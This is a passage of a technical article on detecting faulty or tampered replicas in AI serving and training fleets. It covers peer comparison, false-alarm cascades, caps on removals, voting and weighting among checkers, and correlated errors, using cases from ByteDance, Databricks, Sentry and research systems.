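These figures are best cases, because errors often repeat. If 100 good replicas have a lasting hardware difference like that of the A100s, they fail every round, and the share of correct flags drops from 45% to about 8%. Similarly, if two of the ten bad replicas have faults that the monitor's questions never trigger, they pass every round. Repeating the test also delays the response. With one round a day, a bad replica serves customers for at least three days before the operator acts.

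### Judging a replica by its peers

A monitor needs a baseline for normal behavior. A fixed baseline is hard to set when normal readings change with the workload, so many systems use *peer comparison*, which judges a machine by how far its readings differ from those of machines that should behave the same way. Both examples here come from clusters that train models. Training suits the method because the software divides the work evenly among the machines.

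Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, describe a system that ByteDance had run for over a year on training jobs with up to thousands of machines. It works in four steps:

1. At regular intervals, for example every eight minutes, Minder collects the last 15 minutes of readings from every machine in a job, such as processor use and network traffic.
2. For one kind of reading at a time, a small neural network smooths out the noise. Minder then adds up each machine's distances from all the others.
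3. The machine with the largest total becomes a candidate if its total is far enough above the average for the job.
4. Minder raises an alarm if the same machine remains the candidate for four minutes. If no machine does, it moves on to the next kind of reading.

In one case from ByteDance, a connection inside one machine slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second, and a job on 128 machines ran slowly for 40 minutes while several teams looked for the cause. All the machines had slowed down, so their speed did not show which one was faulty. But a comparison of "pause" packets, which tell other machines to stop transmitting because a buffer is full, showed that the faulty machine was sending far more than the others.

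The four-minute rule is a form of repeated testing. Most faults at ByteDance disturbed the readings for more than five minutes, while harmless fluctuations passed quickly. A shorter wait would cause more false alarms, and a longer one would miss faults that stop the job before the wait is over.

On confirmed faults from the last six months of a nine-month dataset, Minder had a precision of 90.4% (the share of its alarms that were right) and found 88.3% of the faults. A standard statistical method had a precision of 78.8% and found 76.7%. Minder's true precision may be somewhat lower, because Deng and colleagues could not verify every machine it had removed and instead evaluated it on cases where engineers had confirmed the faulty machine by hand. That selection could leave out healthy machines that Minder removed by mistake.

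Applying the same method to a serving fleet is harder, because replicas receive different requests and their readings differ even when they are all healthy. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by having a group of equivalent GPUs repeat a small piece of the training calculation with the same inputs and random numbers. Each GPU condenses its result into a 64-bit signature. If more than half of the signatures match, SCOUT flags the GPUs that differ. If no signature has a majority, it reports a disagreement without flagging any GPU. A group needs at least three members, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which is wrong.

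Healthy GPUs never take exactly the same time, so SCOUT compares times differently. It finds the group's median $m$ and a typical deviation from it, $d$, and flags a time $\tau_i$ if

$$|\tau_i - m| > \kappa d,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the sensitivity. Suppose five GPUs take 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0 milliseconds. The median is 10.0 and the median deviation is 0.1, so the slow GPU is 20 deviations away. With the mean and standard deviation, it would be only 1.8 deviations away, because the slow time shifts the mean and inflates the spread. In a group of five, no value can ever be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

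SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors that Wang injected in one set of tests, including 64 that were almost invisible, and raised no alarm in 30 fault-free runs. The tests used at most 16 GPUs and simulated the faults in software, so the results do not give a miss rate for real defective chips. Thirty fault-free runs are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A system with a 9% false alarm rate would have about a 6% chance of raising no alarm in 30 such runs. The operator of 10,000 replicas needs a rate below 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

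An operator could try the same approach on a serving fleet by sending the same request and seed to several replicas. However, rounding limits exact matching, as it does in a comparison with a trusted reference.

### When the peers share the fault

Peer comparison cancels out anything that affects every replica equally. If a fault adds the same amount $c$ to each reading $x_i$, it also adds $c$ to the median, and

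$$(x_i + c) - \operatorname{median}(x + c) = x_i - \operatorname{median}(x).$$

A fault that shifts every replica equally leaves the distances between them unchanged, so no threshold can expose it. If all five GPUs in the earlier example slow down by 2 milliseconds, the fifth is still the only outlier. Exact comparison has the same limit. Wang acknowledges that corruption goes undetected when all peers share it, and that SCOUT cannot distinguish a wrong value held by the majority from the right one.

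A partly shared fault can be worse, because it can make healthy replicas look faulty. If a faulty update spreads gradually through the fleet of 10,000 replicas, the first 1,000 to receive it stand out. Once 6,000 have it, the 4,000 healthy replicas are the outliers, and software that automatically removes outliers would take them out of service.

The method can also fail when far fewer than half the machines are faulty. At ByteDance, a rebooting network switch can take 32 of 600 machines offline at once, and Minder can barely identify them. Machines in a training job wait for one another, so the disturbance spreads to the rest too quickly for once-per-second readings to capture. Such cases are under 1% of the total at ByteDance, and the switches have their own alarms.

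### Acting on a wrong verdict

In the running example, restarting every good replica the monitor flags would do little harm when traffic is low. If each takes 3.5 minutes to recover, the median in NVIDIA's Dynamo cluster, 500 false alarms would take up about 29 hours of one replica's time. Restarts are more dangerous when the fleet has no spare capacity, which can be when false alarms are most common.

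*Reliable LLM Inference at Scale*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, describes a health check used at Databricks, which serves more than 125 trillion tokens a month. Unusual requests sometimes made an inference engine hang without reporting an error, so the company sent a minimal test request whenever a server had completed no real ones recently, and Kubernetes restarted the server if the test failed. Under heavy load, however, the test requests timed out on healthy but busy servers, and Kubernetes restarted those as well.

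Each false restart shifts load to the remaining servers, which makes their tests more likely to time out. If a fleet runs at a share $u$ of its capacity and loses a share $r$ of its replicas, the load on the rest rises to $u/(1-r)$. At 90% of capacity, losing 5% of the replicas raises the load to about 95%, and losing 10% raises it to 100%. Databricks had several false failures a week and recognised that they could cascade.

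Such a cascade happened at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software. Its AI debugging tool, Seer, calls one of Google's Gemini models in several European regions. To avoid waiting for failed calls, Seer temporarily stopped using any region that had six failures within a short time. Dubey, in *Seer fixes Seer*, reports that on February 21, 2026, the model became intermittently unavailable in the region where Sentry had reserved capacity. Most calls there still succeeded, and Sentry was using only about 12% of what it had reserved, but six failures were enough for Seer to drop the region. The traffic moved to regions without reserved capacity, which began rejecting calls and reached the six-failure limit too. Within minutes Seer had excluded every European region, and 80% to 90% of requests for its issue summaries failed.

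The failures that Seer counted were real, but a failure count is weak evidence about a region's health without the total number of calls. Suppose 1% of calls to a region fail. With 100 calls in the time window, there is less than a 0.1% chance of six or more failures. With 1,000 calls, the chance is 93%. A region can therefore fail the check just because it gets more traffic. Sentry had set the limit months earlier, when its load was different, and after the outage it began replacing the count with an error rate.

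### Remedies for false removals

Databricks solved its problem by giving test requests the highest priority, so they no longer wait behind customers' requests. False failures fell from several a week to zero, and the company can still detect a hung server, restart it and have it working in under five minutes. But because the test skips the queue, a server so overloaded that customers' requests time out will now pass. The operator therefore has to measure customers' waiting times separately.

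A *cap on removals* limits the harm from false alarms whatever their cause, even one nobody has foreseen. *Panic threshold* describes the cap in Envoy, a widely used open-source program that distributes traffic among servers. By default, if fewer than 50% of the servers in a group are available and no backup group can make up the shortfall, Envoy ignores health results and sends traffic to every server in the group. Google Cloud's load balancer has a configurable limit on the share of servers it may eject, also 50% by default. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* describes a looser rule that sends traffic to every server if all of them fail their checks.

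These defaults guard against total collapse. In the running example, the monitor would remove 508 replicas, far fewer than a 50% cap allows. With a 1% cap, the operator could remove only the 100 most suspicious replicas at a time, of which five or six would be bad under the threshold table's assumptions. A cap on numbers alone might not have protected Sentry, because the first region that Seer excluded was the one that mattered most. Sentry's immediate fix was to forbid Seer from ever excluding a region with reserved capacity, a rule it already had for its American service but had forgotten to add in Europe.

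Sending traffic to all servers again when too many seem bad is sensible if the likely cause is a faulty check or a temporary overload. It is a poor response to tampering, because it sends customers back to replicas that may have been altered to steal their data. Envoy can be set to send traffic to no servers in this situation, which takes the service down but keeps customer data away from those replicas.

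Measuring machines' health before a change helps the operator avoid blaming the change for older faults. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that had been spreading through a fleet for six days when automation halted it because too many machines in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, and finished the update nine days later.

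A baseline from before the change also exposes the shared faults that peer comparison misses, but it shows only that something changed. Vashishtha describes another firmware update that slowed training by 5% and failed a performance test. The firmware team had lowered a power limit on purpose and accepted the slowdown, but had not told the people who ran the test, and the confusion wasted three days.

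The last remedy is to make a removed replica pass a stricter test than the monitor that flagged it before it returns to service. If passing that monitor once were enough, a bad replica in the running example would have a 20% chance of returning at the first attempt and a 49% chance of returning within three. The AI company Reflection tests the machines that trained its Beam model more strictly. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a repaired machine must first pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses its processors and network connections. The company also uses a two-strike policy to find machines that keep failing the same check.

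With such a test, each false alarm takes up far more replica time than a restart would. Certifying 500 good replicas takes 1,000 to 1,250 hours of replica time. If the monitor runs once a day, this uses about half a percent of the fleet's capacity. If it runs every hour and flags a different 500 each time, more than 10% of the fleet is always out of service. Long certification therefore suits a monitor with few false alarms, or an operator that confirms each alarm before removing any replicas.

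### Why an operator might rely on one monitor

A single monitor can add very little load. NVIDIA's Dynamo software checks the engines it supports with a test request that generates one token. According to NVIDIA's *Health Checks*, the request typically finishes in under 100 milliseconds, and Dynamo turns the check on automatically under Kubernetes. At one request every ten seconds, the check takes up about 1% of an idle replica's time.

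One monitor also makes it clear who is responsible for a wrong verdict. In the halted power-limit update, nobody had adjusted a performance test, and in the Sentry outage, nobody had extended a list of exceptions. Both incidents involved settings that different people had to keep consistent. Every additional checker has its own thresholds and exceptions, and someone has to notice when they no longer fit the fleet.

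Calibrating a monitor also takes work. Testing it on 1,000 replicas known to be good gives its false alarm rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The miss rate is harder to measure because bad replicas are scarce. With ten of them, an estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the operator has to create test faults deliberately. An operator with several monitors must repeat this for each one and also measure how often they err together. Having a single monitor also lets the operator concentrate its security effort on it, restricting who can change its code and recording every change.

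### One blind spot and one target

Any single kind of evidence leaves some faults undetected. At ByteDance, memory errors disturbed a machine's processor use in 80% of cases, but slowed internal connections never did. The pause packets revealed every slowed connection but only 8.6% of the memory errors. A monitor that reads several signals, as Minder does, can detect more faults. But when Deng and colleagues added more GPU readings to Minder, it raised more false alarms as well as finding more of the faults.

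A monitor on the servers cannot measure some faults. *Running LLaMA at Scale* describes moving the writing assistant Superhuman onto Databricks' platform. Measurements from the customer's side revealed a bottleneck in authentication, the step that verifies who is sending a request. The inference dashboards did not show this bottleneck. Periodic quality checks and a comparison of the new service with the old one revealed a different fault, a missing token at the start of each text.

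A lone monitor is also an obvious target. An attacker who can change its results can have it pass one tampered replica and give correct results for the other 9,999. The number of alarms then falls by at most one in about 508, which nobody would notice, and tests with deliberately faulty replicas would still give the expected results. An attacker can also have the monitor flag healthy replicas so that they are removed. A cap on removals limits that damage if the attacker can't change the cap with the same access.

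## Combining reports from several checkers

Adding a checker can help in two ways. The new checker may detect faults that the old one could not, which improves *coverage*. Or it may look for the same faults, so that the two can correct each other's random mistakes, which is *error reduction*. These gains call for opposite rules for combining reports, and an operator that confuses them can end up worse off than with a single checker.

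### Coverage and error reduction

A hash of the weight file can detect altered weights and an arithmetic test can detect a chip that miscalculates, but neither can detect the other fault. A pass from one is therefore no evidence that an alarm from the other is false, so when checkers cover different faults, it makes sense to act on any alarm. False alarms add up across checkers, so each checker needs a low false-alarm rate. Seven checkers that each flag 0.01% of good replicas together flag about 0.07%, but seven that each flag 5% together flag about 30%.

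If all seven checkers run noisy tests for the same fault, a replica that fails one test and passes six is probably healthy, so the operator should act only when a replica fails several tests.

That rule fails badly when only one checker can detect the fault. Suppose the operator requires four alarms out of seven, and the one useful checker misses the fault 20% of the time. The other six each raise an alarm only by accident, on 5% of replicas. Even when the useful checker detects the fault, at least three others must also raise an alarm, so the combined verdict misses the fault 99.8% of the time.

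Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces random errors but doesn't widen the range of problems they can detect. For example, an operator cannot detect a sampling fault by combining activation fingerprints, no matter how many they use.

### Voting with seven independent checkers

Under a *k-of-n rule*, the aggregator calls a replica unhealthy if at least $k$ of its $n$ checkers do. Acting on any alarm is the case $k=1$, and a majority of seven is $k=4$. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the error rates of this rule for independent checkers. If each has a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the combined rates are

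$$M = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i}(1-m)^i m^{n-i}, \qquad F = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} f^i (1-f)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $i$ checkers raise an alarm, and $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the ways to choose which ones. The table applies the formulas to the fleet of 10,000 replicas with ten bad ones. All seven checkers can detect the fault, and each has the same error rates as the single monitor, 20% for misses and 5% for false alarms.

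| Alarms required | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad replicas found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.001% | 30% | 10.0 | 3,014 | 0.3% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.04% | 4.4% | 10.0 | 443 | 2.2% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 0.38% | 10.0 | 38 | 21% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.019% | 9.7 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 5 of 7 | 15% | 0.0006% | 8.5 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 6 of 7 | 42% | 0.00001% | 5.8 | 0.001 | almost 100% |
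| 7 of 7 | 79% | almost 0 | 2.1 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Requiring four of seven checkers to agree works far better than a single monitor can at any threshold. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the single monitor missed 89% of the bad replicas. The same arithmetic would apply to running one monitor seven times if its errors were independent between runs. But seven different checkers can report at the same time, and a persistent hardware quirk that causes errors in one may not affect the others.

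The 83% is an average over replicas with different numbers of alarms. Of those with five alarms, 98% are bad, compared with 38% of those with exactly four and less than 1% of those with three. Replacing one pass with an alarm multiplies the odds that a replica is bad by 76. It therefore makes sense to remove replicas with five or more alarms immediately and retest those with four.

If the operator has to act on a single threshold, four is the best choice when leaving a bad replica in service does between 1.6 and 124 times as much harm as removing a good one. Lowering the threshold to three finds 0.29 more bad replicas on average but adds 36 false alarms, so it is better only if the ratio is above 124. Raising it to five is better only if the ratio is below 1.6.

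The count must include each checker only once. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, point out that copies of one sensor's decision arriving by several routes do not count as additional independent sensors. In an AI fleet, a failed probe that shows up on a dashboard, in a log and in an automatic alert is still one report.

An operator that needs both coverage and error reduction can group its checkers by the faults they detect, hold a vote within each group, and act if any group calls the replica unhealthy. With a fixed number of checkers, more groups means fewer checkers in each. With six checkers in two groups of three, and two alarms needed in a group, the miss rate is about 10% and the false alarm rate is 1.4%. In the example, this produces 144 false alarms, and about 6% of the flags are correct. With three groups of seven and four alarms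 needed in a group, 62% of the flags are correct, but the operator has to run 21 checkers.

### Getting more from the same checkers

Abraham Wald's sequential test avoids much of the work of running all seven checkers on every replica. The operator collects reports one at a time and stops when the evidence is clear. In the example, each alarm multiplies the odds that a replica is bad by 16, and each pass divides them by 4.75. To match the error rates of the four-of-seven rule, the operator can stop once the reports have multiplied the odds by about 5,000 or divided them by about 30.

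Three passes in a row divide the odds that a replica is bad by 107, and 86% of good replicas pass their first three checks. A good replica needs about 3.4 reports on average instead of seven, which roughly halves the work. A replica with mixed results may need more reports than there are checkers, in which case some checkers have to test it again.

Votes also discard information, because a checker whose score is far above its threshold counts no more than one whose score is just over it. Abdelkader and colleagues note that combining scores typically works better than combining yes-or-no decisions. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier for the single monitor, averaging seven independent scores reduces the miss rate from 3.3% to about 0.1% at the same false alarm rate. But the scores must be on a common scale, and one broken checker that reports an enormous number can dominate the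 average, whereas in a vote it can change the count by only one.

### The jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote among fallible judges can be more reliable than any one of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem assumes that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers of voters) and approaches 1.

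To see why, add two voters to a group of odd size $n$. They can change the result only if it depended on a single vote. They turn a wrong majority into a right one if the right side was one vote short and both newcomers are right. They do the opposite if the right side was ahead by one vote and both are wrong. The difference between these two chances is

$$\binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,(2p-1),$$

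which is positive if $p$ is greater than one half and negative if it is less.

Condorcet's version sets too low a standard for health checks. If ten replicas in 10,000 are bad, a checker that calls every replica healthy is right 99.9% of the time, yet a majority vote of such checkers will never find a fault. A later version of the theorem requires voters to be independent and right more than half of the time in each possible state, which here means both when a replica is bad and when it is good. The seven checkers in the example are accurate enough, because each correctly classifies 80% of bad replicas and 95% of good ones.

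Adding checkers makes a majority vote worse at catching a subtle fault that each checker misses 60% of the time. If the checkers err independently, a vote requiring four alarms out of seven would miss the fault 71% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 checkers would miss it 83% of the time. The problem is the majority threshold. Bad replicas still set off 40% of the checkers on average, compared with 5% for good ones, so with enough checkers, any threshold between those two shares makes both missed faults and false alarms rare. Even with seven checkers, lowering the threshold from four alarms to three reduces the miss rate from 71% to 42%, but adds about 36 false alarms per 10,000 good replicas.

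Independence is harder to secure, because checkers that never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty evidence.

### Weighting checkers by reliability

Real checkers differ in quality, so an alarm from one may deserve more weight than an alarm from another. If the error rates are known and the errors are independent, the best way to combine the votes is to add up log-likelihood ratios. Engineers who work with sensor networks call this the Chair-Varshney rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of replicas that are bad, and $m_i$ and $f_i$ the miss rate and false alarm rate of checker $i$. The logarithm of the odds that a replica is bad is then

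$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{\text{alarms}} \ln\frac{1-m_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{passes}} \ln\frac{m_i}{1-f_i}.$$

Suppose an operator has five checkers: a comparison with a reference implementation, a set of graded questions, and complaint counts from each of three large customers. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate | An alarm adds | A pass adds |
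|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison | 5% | 1% | 4.55 | −2.99 |
| Graded questions | 30% | 5% | 2.64 | −1.15 |
| Each customer's complaints | 60% | 10% | 1.39 | −0.41 |

With ten bad replicas in 10,000, the sum starts at −6.91. One replica fails the reference comparison and the graded questions, but none of its three customers complains more than usual. Its total is about −0.93, so the odds are 0.39 to 1 and the replica has a 28% chance of being bad. Another replica passes both tests, but all three customers complain more than usual. Its evidence almost cancels out, and the chance that it is bad stays at 0.1%.

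A simple majority vote would remove the second replica, which has three alarms, and keep the first, which has two. The weighted rule would keep the second. Removing the first is worthwhile if leaving a bad replica in service does more than 2.5 times as much harm as removing a good one.

*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the sum so that each checker has a single weight, $\ln\frac{(1-m_i)(1-f_i)}{m_i f_i}$, which the aggregator adds only if that checker raises an alarm. The weight is 7.5 for the reference comparison and 1.8 for each customer's complaints. If all the checkers have the same error rates, their weights are equal and the aggregator only needs to count alarms, so the four-of-seven rule is a special case of this one.

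*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes an even simpler case, in which a checker is right with the same probability $p$ whether the replica is good or bad. The checker's weight is then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so one checker that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are each right 60% of the time.

If a checker raised no false alarms during calibration, its estimated false alarm rate is zero. This gives its alarm infinite weight, so it would override all the other checkers. SCOUT, for example, raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but that record would not justify letting it override the others. A common correction adds one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary pass to the record. For 30 clean runs, this gives a false alarm rate of 1/32, or about 3%.

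### Estimating reliability without known answers

Often nobody knows the checkers' error rates, because nobody knows for certain which replicas were bad. Dawid and Skene faced a similar problem in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that could contain mistakes. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. Applied to a fleet, it works like this:

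1. Make a first guess about every replica, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each checker's miss rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to weight the reports and recalculate the probability that each replica is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

It may seem impossible to grade checkers without an answer key, but their agreement with one another contains the necessary information. Suppose three independent checkers, A, B and C, are each equally accurate on good and bad replicas. If A is right with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, the share of replicas on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is $(2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$. Suppose A and B agree on 82% of replicas, and C agrees with each of them on 58%. The differences are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, so

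$$(2p_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.64 \times 0.16}{0.16} = 0.64.$$

A is therefore right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 60% for C. It also has a second solution, in which A and B are right 10% of the time and C 40%. To rule out the second solution, the operator has to assume that most of the checkers are better than guessing.

Two checkers give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate each one's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers, but calibrated it with 400 human-labelled cases. In a fleet, replicas with deliberate faults could serve as the labelled cases.

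Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges of unequal quality, and weights learned this way beat a simple majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine real language models as judges on four sets of questions. Dawid-Skene did better than majority voting on one set (89.5% correct against 88.7%), worse on another (70.7% against 72.0%), and about the same on the other two. The judges' errors were correlated, and the method can treat agreement on a shared error as a sign of accuracy. It also assumes that each checker behaves consistently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, so a checker that earns a high weight and then starts lying can use that weight to distort the result.

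The method does not require the operator to know which replicas were bad, but it can estimate miss rates only from bad replicas. Rare faults are therefore still a problem, as they are when an operator calibrates a single monitor.

### Panorama: clients as checkers

A component's clients, the programs that send it requests, are well placed to check it because they can detect when it fails them. But they usually retry or give up without reporting the error to a failure detector. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, a system that collects evidence of these errors from clients.

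Panorama includes a tool that analyses a program's source code and inserts reporting instructions where the program deals with other components. Each report records the time, the observer, the component it observed, that component's apparent status, and the *context*, meaning what the observer was doing at the time. Panorama then reaches a verdict in three steps:

1. It groups the reports by observer, so a client that sends hundreds of them still has only one vote.
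2. It goes through each observer's reports from newest to oldest, separately for each context. If an older report conflicts with the newer status, it stops after a few more steps, which favours recent evidence. The observer's summary for that context is "unhealthy" if its latest report is, or if healthy reports are not a strict majority.
3. For each context, it takes a majority vote of the observers' summaries.

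Huang and colleagues considered two simpler rules. Using only the latest report would make a component that fails intermittently look healthy after each success. Treating any recent failure as decisive would let one client with problems of its own get a healthy component marked as failed. Grouping reports by client similarly prevents one client from outweighing the others by sending more reports. If one client reports 40 failed writes and two others report five successful writes each, counting reports gives 40 to 10 against the component, while counting clients gives two to one in its favour.

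Panorama uses several observers to reduce errors and several contexts to cover more kinds of failure. For example, a disk fault may block writes but leave reads unaffected. Panorama judges each context separately, so many reports of successful reads cannot outvote the reports of failed writes.

A request can look successful even when the component that should process it has failed. In one incident with ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, the thread that processed requests had died, but another thread kept adding requests to the dead thread's queue. Each hand-off looked like a success because the queue had room, so an early version of Panorama detected no fault. The later version marks such a request as pending until there is evidence that the component has completed it, and treats too many pending requests as a sign of failure. An AI gateway that queues requests could hide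 a dead engine in the same way.

Huang and colleagues tested Panorama on four widely used systems, none of them an AI service: ZooKeeper, the databases Cassandra and HBase, and the storage system HDFS. They reproduced 15 real gray failures that had caused severe disruption while the systems appeared healthy. Panorama detected all 15 in 0.2 to 7 seconds, most in under 3. They also tested each system's built-in detector and two others, Falcon and the φ accrual detector. In 14 cases, none of these found the failure within 300 seconds. In the other case, Cassandra's built-in detector found it after 86 seconds.

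The gap is this large partly because the team chose failures during which the systems had appeared healthy. Panorama's detection times may also be slightly too short, because Huang and colleagues counted detection from the first report that contributed to the verdict, not from when a majority formed. For ordinary crashes, where the built-in detectors work, the difference was smaller. Panorama was faster in most cases and took about the same time in the rest.

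In a 25-hour run of ZooKeeper under normal conditions, 705 of Panorama's 797,219 verdicts were "unhealthy", all of them in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. This rate of less than 0.1% can't be compared with the false alarm rates in the running example, because Panorama judged the same few components repeatedly. The team also overloaded some of ZooKeeper's servers. When one overloaded server wrongly reported that the leader was failing, the others outvoted it, but with many servers overloaded, their reports led Panorama to judge a healthy leader unhealthy.

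Panorama slowed the systems it monitored by less than 3%, and its simple majority rule worked because errors and timeouts are strong evidence of failure. Clients of a language model could report a hung engine or a broken connection just as reliably. They would judge answer quality much less reliably, so an operator would need to weight their reports on quality by measured error rates.

### Agora: a monitor that depends on reports

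An operator that owns its machines can test them directly, even if it also uses its clients' reports. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose operator cannot directly test most of the machines. The network trains a language model on volunteers' computers connected over the internet, so it is not a serving fleet. In its public run, 330 contributor nodes, most with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times.

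The operator cannot log in to a contributor's machine or query its state. Instead, the operator's Health Monitor joins the network as an ordinary node that does no training, and reads what the other nodes publish in a shared directory. Each entry expires unless its node renews it regularly, so when a node crashes or leaves, its entries soon disappear. The Health Monitor stores regular snapshots because the directory keeps no history.

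The Health Monitor also compares the directory entries with records that the contributors do not control. A separate service, the Authorizer, admits each node and assigns it to one of seven stages, each of which holds part of the model. The monitor checks that every node in the directory was admitted and is serving its assigned stage, and that each stage has enough working copies. Reports of training progress must come from the *trainers*, the nodes that send batches of text through the stages. The monitor verifies the trainers' signatures on these reports. If another node forges a report, the monitor records that node's identity so the operator can exclude it.

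A second service, the Metrics Monitor, collects figures that each node reports about itself, such as GPU use, memory and network traffic, and raises an alert when a value crosses a threshold. Each worker also applies rules to its own logs. If it fails two of its last three attempts to average its weights with the other workers in its stage, it shuts itself down and can apply to rejoin. The operator does not need access to the machine to enforce this two-of-three rule.

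These checks are better at finding missing, misplaced or unauthorised nodes than nodes that compute wrong results. A current directory entry, like a heartbeat, is evidence that a node is running, and a signature shows who sent a report but not whether it is true. The trainers' reports include the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, which a faulty worker could raise. But each batch passes through one worker in every stage, so a single high loss could be due to any of seven workers. Identifying the faulty worker would require comparing many batches that took different routes.

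## How independent the checkers really are

The four-of-seven vote makes 83% of flags correct only if its seven checkers err independently. Real checkers often make the same mistakes because they compare replicas with the same reference, use the same logs or test them with the same questions. When bad replicas are rare, even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes undoes most of the gain from voting.

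### What independence means

Two checkers are *conditionally independent* if, once the replica's true state is known, an error by one gives no information about whether the other has erred. For bad replicas, this means

$$P(\text{both miss} \mid \text{bad}) = P(A \text{ misses} \mid \text{bad}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid \text{bad}),$$

and the same must hold for false alarms on good replicas. With more than two checkers, the product rule has to hold for every subset of them. The definition fixes the true state because the reports themselves ought to be related, since accurate checkers respond to the same faults.

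Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of bad replicas. If they are independent, both miss the same replica 4% of the time. If both miss it 8.8% of the time, a miss by one raises the chance of a miss by the other from 20% to 44%. The *correlation* of their errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Here it is

$$\rho = \frac{0.088 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.3.$$

Checkers with different owners, code and vendors can still make correlated errors. Littlewood (1996) complains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that builders of fault-tolerant software used the word "independence" loosely, as if developing programs independently were enough to make them fail independently. Two companies that each compare a replica with the same faulty release of vLLM can both flag it wrongly. Conversely, one team could write an arithmetic test and a latency monitor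 whose errors have little in common.

### Common causes in a serving fleet

A *common cause* is one fault or influence that makes several checkers err together. A serving fleet has several likely ones:

- One reference implementation. If it uses an outdated prompt template, every checker that relies on it can flag healthy replicas. If it has the same bug as the replicas, all those checkers pass bad ones.
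- One telemetry pipeline. If the pipeline drops a server's error counts, every checker that reads them sees a healthy server.
- One test set. Seven graders that ask the same questions all miss a fault that those questions don't trigger.
- One hardware type. The rounding differences of a healthy A100 can raise its score on several kinds of output comparison at once.
- One model family used as judge. Models that grade answers may have learned the same misconceptions, and may share them with the model they are grading.

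He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, list further causes of matching errors among AI agents that approve changes to computer systems, including shared prompts, tools and sources of retrieved information. Honest checkers can make matching errors for any of these reasons, and a group of lying checkers can also produce them on purpose.

Debugging all seven checkers on the same collection of known faults improves each one, but it may also make them more alike, which can create a common cause of failure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs that vote.

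Designers of safety equipment often summarise common causes in a *β-factor*, the probability that when one channel fails, the others have failed too because of a common cause. Littlewood cites earlier work with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. In that work's example, a system needs two of its three channels to function and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% with realistic common causes. Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as channels improve, because engineers may remove the separate faults and leave the common ones.

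### The effective number of checkers

Correlation reduces the value of averaging. Suppose $n$ checkers have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent checkers would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The correlated set is therefore worth

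$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent checkers, which is the *effective number of checkers*. Seven checkers with a correlation of 0.3 count as $7/2.8 = 2.5$. Twenty count as 3.0, and no number of them can count as more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

### What correlation does to the vote

A simple model shows the effect on the running example. For 30% of replicas, chosen at random, a common cause makes all seven checkers copy one draw, which is wrong as often as a single checker would be. For the other 70%, they err independently. Any two checkers then have an error correlation of 0.3. The four-of-seven rule has a miss rate of

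$$0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 3.3\% = 8.3\%$$

and a false alarm rate of

$$0.3 \times 5\% + 0.7 \times 0.019\% = 1.5\%.$$

In the fleet of 10,000 replicas with ten bad ones, the vote flags about nine of the bad replicas and 151 good ones, so only about 6% of the flagged replicas are bad. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

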